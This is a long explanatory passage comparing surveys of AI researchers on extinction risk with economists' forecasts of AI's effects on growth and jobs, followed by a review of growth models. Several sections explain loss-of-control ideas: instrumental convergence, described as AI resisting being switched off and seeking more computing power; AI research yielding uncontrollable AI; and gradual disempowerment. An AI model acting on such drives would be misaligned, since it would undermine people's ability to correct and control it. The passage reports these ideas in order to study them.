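With so many categories, it was hard for any one worry to get a large share, and related worries were counted separately. The answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" went under existential risk. Another answer, that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) was approaching before anyone had made it safe, went under "safety". Adding "safety" and two other categories, "advanced AI" and "disempowerment", to existential risk and to alignment and control gives a total of 12.0%, more than malicious use. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could count in several categories.

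But merging categories would also raise the share of answers for other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Jobs, inequality and the loss of skills together account for as much as 13.2%. So whether jobs rank above or below loss of control depends a good deal on how the coders grouped the answers.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because respondents named only one worry and nobody asked them whether extinction concerned them. Someone who named misinformation may have ranked extinction second, or not worried about it at all. Karanam is more careful in the article itself, writing that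 the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

### Why both results can be true

Neither survey's result can be worked out from the other's. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation because it is already happening, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and UCL would report that 0% named existential risk. If instead three researchers were certain AI would kill everyone and the other 97 were certain it wouldn't, AI Impacts would report a median of zero and UCL would report 3%.

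AI Impacts' respondents resemble the first of these imaginary groups. The team asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, ranks the scenarios by their answers. The spread of false information came first, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth.

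Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, the source of the 5% figure, ranked misinformation well above extinction. They ranked mass unemployment below extinction, the reverse of the order in UCL's table. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts described a world with almost no human work left, while UCL's category included any job loss.

Most researchers evidently don't worry about extinction first, which is odd if they believe it has a 5% chance of happening. In the earlier illustration, extinction became the larger expected loss once its probability passed 0.9%, so a researcher who accepted that arithmetic should put it first. Researchers may worry about what is close at hand instead of multiplying probability by harm, or they may not hold the 5% estimate very firmly.

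AI researchers may also judge how serious a problem is separately from how useful it is to work on now. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

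### Objections to asking for a probability

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that many respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research that did.

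His complaint about the assumption applies to the question on long-run effects, but the three questions about extinction didn't include any such assumption, and their medians were at least as high. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer.

Another machine-learning researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but AI Impacts found that this made little difference to the results. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared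 with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was noticeably lower only among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, at 48%.

AI Impacts' main defence in its reply is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5%. If worried researchers had been more likely to take the survey and had raised the result, this group's median should have been lower. The matching median is good evidence that a small group of activists did not produce the result. But it also supports Dietterich, because a guess from someone who has hardly considered the question is weak evidence about the risk.

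The survey is therefore more useful as a record of opinion than as a forecast. AI Impacts largely accepts this, saying that the estimates are rough and that different wordings produce inconsistent answers. It argues that the estimates are still worth having because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and because governments base decisions on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

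O'Donovan and colleagues make the broader criticism that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This criticism applies more to the headlines about the survey than to the survey itself. AI Impacts published the full distribution of answers, and 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. The survey also found that more than half of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

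### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

AI risk researchers sometimes suspect that colleagues who are calm about the risks don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

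One of the terms Field asked about was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system that runs a warehouse and a system that searches for new drugs would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Both would also do better with more computing power. The idea is central to the case for worrying about loss of control because it implies that an AI could resist correction without being hostile to people.

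Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The study's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, which is too low because at least 37% knew a little about it or more.

Respondents who knew the term were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. That is a weak link, though Field calls it strong in the conclusion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most from an AI safety fellowship. They knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the rest, so they alone could have produced some of the correlation.

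AI Impacts found a similar pattern, with the same ambiguity. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

A better test of cause and effect is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also little exposure to the arguments. Still, the result does not support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the idea to them.

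Many respondents seem to have held the idea without knowing the term. Just over half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. While 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a person can think a risk deserves attention and also think that others exaggerate it.

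Field's respondents divided more clearly over what AI is. Some saw it as a tool that people can always switch off, and others as something that could come to pursue its own aims. There is a slight sign of the same division in the UCL survey, where about 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it was inevitable.

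### How far the answers have aged

Both large surveys are old for this field. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected it to take about 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's wording had ruled out human help, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but it was far too cautious about the pace of progress. Researchers who underestimated that pace may since have become more or less worried about AI's risks.

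AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists those results only as "coming soon". The 2026 studies asked other kinds of people. The experts in the study on prioritising AI risks most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, which fits UCL's finding on malicious use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard audience that answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range.

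That is about ten times the researchers' median, and much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend. The organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked the question after more than two years of further progress in AI. The result is little evidence of what AI researchers think, but it is a reason to be cautious about any survey of people who attend because the subject interests them.

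### Researchers and the public

The UCL team took some of its questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics so it could compare researchers' answers with the public's.

| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

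The two groups differed much less about harms. When they chose from a list of possible negative effects, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in the top three. Job loss was not in either group's top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

Researchers are more optimistic than the public mainly because they expect more good from AI, especially in education and work. Over a third of the public saw no benefit in any area. The researchers' hopes for work are relevant to the 7.1% who named jobs as their greatest worry, because many of their colleagues thought AI would make work better. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, but the UCL team found no substantial differences when it looked at UK researchers separately.

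American surveys had similar results. In August 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel of randomly selected people, and it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. They also describe a study by Luye Bao and colleagues, who found that 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. Scepticism was more common among the public (25.3%) than among the scientists (9.5%).

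These surveys suggest that many AI researchers both expect large benefits from AI and want controls on it. A politician who hears only that experts are "optimistic about AI" could easily miss their support for controls and conclude that they want less regulation.

### How people use the numbers in arguments about policy

According to Scientific American, headlines about the results AI Impacts published in January 2024 reported in various ways that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. They left out "severe disempowerment" and presented the median of widely varying guesses as a measured risk. Critics repeated the complaint that such claims distract from present harms like discrimination.

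America's New Majority Project's *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns* uses the same survey but doesn't mention extinction. It cites the shares of researchers worried about false information, manipulated public opinion and authoritarian control, and argues for more research to reduce the risks. It reports that 70% wanted more such research, up 31 points from 2016, but Grace and colleagues' figures show a rise of 21 points, from 49%. Respondents also saw a very broad definition of "AI safety research". It included work on making systems easier to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so the 70% doesn't measure support for work on extinction risk.

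O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL draw the opposite lesson for governments. They present the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and advise policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead. They also say that researchers treat AI as a "normal technology", but this fits their data imperfectly, because 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. There may be good reasons to put present harms first, but the 3% is a poor one, because it is the share of researchers who ranked a risk first, not the share who thought it was real. About 93% of the same researchers named something other than unemployment, so by the same reasoning governments could set unemployment aside too.

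## A forecasting study of economists, AI experts and the public

Neither AI Impacts' survey nor UCL's shows why someone expects no mass unemployment. That person may think AI will improve slowly, or that the economy will cope even if AI improves fast.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two reasons. Ezra Karger, who also worked on the experiment with the lightning example, is at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Many of the co-authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

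### Forecasts under three assumptions about AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents first made *unconditional* forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, which took into account everything they believed about AI. They then made *conditional* forecasts, which assumed that AI would reach a particular level by the end of 2030, and said how likely each level was. Finally, they estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, and said which ones they supported.

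| By the end of 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI outdoes every freelance engineer |
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
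| Robots | Some can unload a dishwasher | They do dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios counted AI as capable of a task only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it. An economist could therefore fully accept the rapid scenario and still expect regulation or slow-moving companies to delay its effects.

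The sample is small and unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey, perhaps because it took a day's work. They invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, calls the 69 economists who took part "leading economists", which somewhat overstates their standing. The 69 were younger than the economists invited and more often European. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented, the results changed little.

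### Fast progress and ordinary growth

Economists see a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet most of their forecasts for the economy stay close to the recent trend. The table gives their median forecasts. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress.

| | Recent level | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
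|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

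The economists did expect AI to have some effect. They forecast growth of 2.5% to 2030, while eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at were around 2%. Because small differences in growth add up, the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast.

Even in the rapid scenario, everything the economists expected had a precedent. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Labour force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

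Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation to AI by comparing two scenarios. The economists expect participation to fall 7 points from its early-2026 level of 62% in the rapid scenario, but only 2.8 points in the slow one, mostly because of an ageing population and other trends. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, and 4.2% of 270 million adults is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues round this down to "roughly half" and 10 million jobs. Strictly, these are people who have left the labour force rather than jobs, and AI may cause some of the fall in the slow scenario too. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for Congress, expects participation to stay near 62% until 2050, so the economists are more pessimistic than official forecasters even if AI progress is slow.

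Economists expected unemployment of 6% in the rapid scenario. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could raise it to 10–20% within five years. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so a politician who watched only that figure could miss most of the 10 million.

The economists also disagreed with company leaders about whose work is at risk. In the rapid scenario, they expected white-collar jobs to still make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, while manual and industrial trades shrink from 13% to 8% and care and service work grows. Superforecasters expected the white-collar share to fall to 16%. Yet on a standard measure, the occupations that economists expected to grow were no less exposed to AI than those they expected to shrink.

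AI experts expected faster growth than the public in the rapid scenario, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year by 2050, compared with 4.5%. The public expected the smallest fall in labor force participation, to 57.7%, compared with 54% among AI experts. In this sample, the public expected less damage to employment than the experts did, although it is often said to be the group that worries about jobs.

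### The reasons they gave, and how unsure they were

Economists most often said they forecast modest growth because new technology takes time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some said trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration could cancel out part of the gain from AI. Others thought shortages of energy and chips would hold AI back, since power plants and data centres take years to build. Several doubted that a rich country could keep growing at more than 10% a year, because none ever has.

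The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all this. Some of them thought GDP might stop being a useful measure, since it isn't clear, for instance, whether the United States would still exist or whether a factory in space would count towards its GDP.

Most of these reasons are about delay, so they support a forecast for 2030 better than one for 2050. If AI can do most human work by 2030, firms would have 20 years to reorganise around it before 2050. Growth would then stay at 3.5% only if bottlenecks lasted or new ones appeared.

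The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. At today's population, 45.5% participation would mean about 45 million fewer people in the labour force. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%. A government that planned only for the median would be unprepared for an outcome these economists considered fairly possible.

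Karger and colleagues suspect that some respondents kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Someone looking at a graph where growth has stayed between 0% and 6% may hesitate to enter 15%. Karger's lightning experiment suggests that such an effect could be large.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

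The economist Tom Cunningham had already given a different explanation for why forecasters disagree. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compared published forecasts, which range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to about 30 points in a model of explosive growth. He concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists would make similar forecasts if they agreed on how capable AI would become.

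Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what happens in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what happens in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
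| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and disagreement about its pace accounts for 0.3%. This is the reverse of what Cunningham's account would suggest.

The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of about 2%. They differ mainly about how likely rapid progress is, and disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the spread, compared with 3% for disagreement about effects.

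The middle half of the economists in the study gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7% and 20%, and the typical economist expected it to raise growth by roughly one percentage point. That 13-point difference in probability therefore changes a growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. Even when they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2030 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

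This test counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Respondents gave full ranges only for their unconditional forecasts and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, which the middle half put anywhere from 17% to 60%. The error is probably small for 2030, because median growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Moving 43 percentage points of probability between them changes a growth forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

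Each scenario also covers both software and robots. An economist who imagined capable software and clumsy robots would forecast different effects from one who took the description literally. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists may agree about AI in 2030 but disagree widely about how much it will improve by 2050, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. The share of the spread in participation forecasts attributed to disagreement about economic effects rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050, and part of that increase could well be disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

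The published forecasts Cunningham uses as evidence start from different assumptions about AI, so comparing them can't show what the forecasters would predict from the same one. If Cunningham were right about the people in Karger's survey, their forecasts should have moved closer together once they all assumed rapid progress, but they moved further apart. The middle half of AI experts' growth forecasts for 2050 ran from 2.1% to 5.5% in the unconditional forecasts and from 3.1% to 10% in the rapid scenario.

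Some respondents may have accepted the rapid scenario without really picturing it. In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admitted after two years of work on the economics of AI, "I feel like I didn't really take AGI literally until recently." Someone filling in an eight-hour survey could easily fail to take it literally too.

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, included a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in Karger's main sample, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was the same 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it fits Karger's view that economists can become more impressed by AI without expecting much more growth.

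Karger's conclusion seems right for these economists' forecasts for 2030, but it is less certain for 2050. It also may not apply to people such as Kokotajlo, who expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about progress, who probably disagree with most economists about both AI and economics.

Forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. In the rapid scenario, the four groups' median forecasts for participation in 2050 were between 54% and 57.7%, while the middle half of AI experts' forecasts ranged from 44% to 61%. Knowing that someone is an economist or works at an AI company therefore helps little in guessing how many jobs they expect AI to destroy.

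### The split over policy

Economists and the public were much further apart on some policies than on forecasts.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of past salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
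| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The other two policies were a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI.

The public expected less job loss than economists did, so gloomier public forecasts can't explain the split over a job guarantee. Economists predicted that the guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other policies, but 56.8% of them still opposed it. Most economists supported the more generous unemployment benefit, and some did so because it would keep society stable, even though they expected it to do nothing for growth or participation.

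So economists must have judged the policies by something other than the two effects they forecast. They may have worried about cost or the kind of work the government would find for people, or they may have valued a guaranteed job less than the public did. Values, which played little part in the podcast arguments about jobs, may have more influence when people choose policies.

The 71.8% support for retraining is not tied to any scenario, because Karger and colleagues asked whether the government should adopt each policy without saying how fast AI would improve. An economist could support retraining today and want something much bigger in the rapid scenario. Several wrote that AI might advance faster than people could retrain, and some respondents thought a basic income would then become inevitable. Economists expected retraining to raise participation in the rapid scenario by one point in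 2030, less than half of the 2.4-point gap between their rapid and slow forecasts for that year, so even its supporters did not expect it to close the gap.

### Loss of control in an economic survey

The rapid scenario resembles what worries AI risk researchers. By 2030, AI would cut years of research to days and, in the fuller description, run a business like a highly competent chief executive. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued that AI this good at research could quickly produce far more capable and possibly uncontrollable AI. The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050 implies either that this doesn't happen or that it hardly affects the economy.

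Karger and colleagues didn't ask about loss of control, but some economists mentioned existential risk anyway, as one of several things that might reduce GDP. That is more than one would expect from a survey on economic growth, but it shows only that some of them had thought of the risk.

The format would also have hidden most of their concern. Suppose an economist thinks the rapid scenario carries a 5% chance of human extinction, the median figure in AI Impacts' survey. The economist gives low, median and high growth forecasts, with a 10% chance that growth falls below the low one. Extinction accounts for only half of that 10%, so it reduces the low forecast somewhat and hardly changes the median. The low forecast would have to reflect extinction itself only if the economist put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

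Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to see in the results. In the comfortable version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP grows and households live well while people lose influence over the economy. The survey's closest measure is the labour share, which AI experts expected to fall to 40% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Someone worried about disempowerment might find that figure more alarming than the jobs forecast, but it doesn't show who would get the rest of the income or whether people would still control the AI.

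All six policies deal with income, work or the speed of AI development. None would test AI systems or limit what they may do, and the Manhattan Project would speed up their development. A legislator can learn from the survey whether economists prefer retraining to a job guarantee, but not whether they would rather spend the money on keeping AI under control.

### Progress since the survey

Most respondents answered before the biggest AI advances of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He was usually more optimistic about progress than other forecasters.

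| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
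| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In Karger's study, superforecasters also gave rapid progress the lowest probability of any group, 12.6%. Their recent record is a reason to give that estimate less weight.

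"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different set of forecasts and found that the median was about right on most tests. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, forecasters predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their only large underestimate was 20 points, on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd's two clear misses were both forecasts for the end of 2026. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue by then, $225 billion, may turn out too high, though revenue is still within the range he gave.

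Slow progress now looks much less likely than the 38.6% economists gave it, at least for software and research. In mathematics, AI has already done things that fit the rapid scenario better than the moderate one. Programming is less clear, because three hours of reliable work is far short of the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario. Todd's comparison doesn't cover robots, which matter a great deal to a forecast about jobs because much paid work is physical.

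The economic forecasts have been more accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This only weakly supports the economists' argument about delay, because people who expect a sudden change around 2030 would also expect little to have happened yet. People also took up AI at work faster than forecasters had expected (last row of the table), which is slight evidence against the argument.

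To forecast anything like an economic explosion or a collapse in employment, the economists would have to change their view of what very capable AI does to an economy, not just of how fast AI will progress. Weighting their median forecasts for the three scenarios by the probabilities they gave yields growth of 2.6% and labor force participation of 57.6% in 2050. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and cut that of slow progress to 10%, growth would rise to only 3.1% and participation would fall to 56.2%.

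## Why growth models disagree about what AI will do to the economy

The economists in Karger's study expected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. The published forecasts that Cunningham compared vary far more, reaching around 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2% growth.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts two economists who both think AI is impressive. Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios include growth of 18% a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. The annual gap is about 250-fold.

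### Acemoglu's multiplication

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, gives the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for working out how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If a household spends 5% of its budget on bus fares and fares fall by a fifth, its cost of living falls by 1%. Acemoglu similarly calculated the gain from AI by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

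Acemoglu took his numbers from other people's research:

1. AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by what workers earn for it.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. This leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In experiments with customer-service staff and professional writers, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.
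4. The gain in total factor productivity is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years.

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year (0.06 in Acemoglu's plain-language version in Fortune, 2024). It would make an economy growing at 2% a year double in size about a year sooner. GDP would rise a little more than productivity because firms would also invest more.

The estimate is low mainly because it assumes firms will use AI for only 4.6% of tasks. Even if AI made those tasks free, the rule would give a gain of only 4.6%. If firms used AI for all of the 20%, with the same saving per task, the gain would be 2.9%. The figure that reduces 20% to 4.6% came from a study of computer vision, software that recognises images, so it is a shaky guide to how widely firms will use systems that write, program and do research.

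Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. These tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and outcomes. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and may not be known for months. After allowing for hard tasks like this, he lowered the estimate to 0.53%.

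A task can be "easy" in this sense even if people find it very hard. A mathematical proof is extremely hard to find, but a computer can check it, so Acemoglu could accept an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still doubt that AI will soon run a hospital ward. In his World Bank slides, *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), Acemoglu cited research in which programmers worked up to 56% faster with AI, but he described the overall results as mixed.

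The calculation leaves out new products and the possibility that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Both matter a great deal to people who expect faster growth.

### How growth could explode

Acemoglu's method gives a one-off rise in productivity. Growth would explode only if AI produced output that paid for more AI, which then produced more output.

This loop doesn't work today because production needs people. A bakery that buys ten more ovens will sell little more bread unless it also hires bakers. People can use their savings to buy ovens, but not to increase the number of bakers in the country. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what standard growth models imply if machines can replace the bakers.

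Suppose 100 robots can produce output worth 40 robots in a year. People consume half of the output, and five robots wear out. There are 115 robots the next year and about 132 the year after, so the economy grows by 15% a year without any new inventions. If the robots also become better at building robots, the growth rate rises. The labour share falls towards zero, because the robots' output keeps growing and people's output does not.

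A forecast of explosive growth does not by itself imply that workers become poor, because wages could still go up. If people remain even slightly better than robots at some kinds of work, a vast supply of robots makes that work more valuable. But if land or some other natural resource is scarce, wages could stagnate or fall. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the effect on wages as deeply uncertain, though they are confident about the effect on growth.

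The effect of automating research but not production would be less certain. More researchers produce more ideas, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Economists summarise this in one number, the returns to research. An estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy implies returns of about one third, so if the research workforce grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year. Automating research alone would make growth explode only if the returns were above one.

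With returns of one third and a population growing by 1% a year, automating research would eventually raise the rate of technical progress from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year. There could still be a burst of progress first. Using a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, matching the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as efficient as the brain.

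The returns also vary by field. They may be around five for computer chips and appear to be above one for software. If AI research resembles those fields more than it resembles the economy as a whole, it could speed up explosively even without robots. Trammell and Korinek warn that these estimates leave out ideas borrowed from other fields and inputs other than researchers.

When AI automates research and also does much of the production, each loop feeds the other. Better technology raises output, some of the output buys more machines, and the machines do more research. In a simple version of the model with fully automated research, growth explodes if

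returns to research ÷ (1 − capital's share of income) > 1.

If the returns to research and capital's share are both one third, the left-hand side is 0.5 and growth does not explode. If machines did so much of the work that capital's share rose to 80%, the left-hand side would be about 1.7. The threshold is a capital share of two thirds, so enough automation would make growth explode even with the lower estimate of the returns to research.

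Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, gave three reasons AI might speed up growth about tenfold. First, firms could add AI workers as needed, so a larger economy could again produce a larger workforce and more ideas. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a large jump in output. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and alignment failures, and found that none clearly ruled out explosive growth, but they also concluded that nobody should be highly confident of it.

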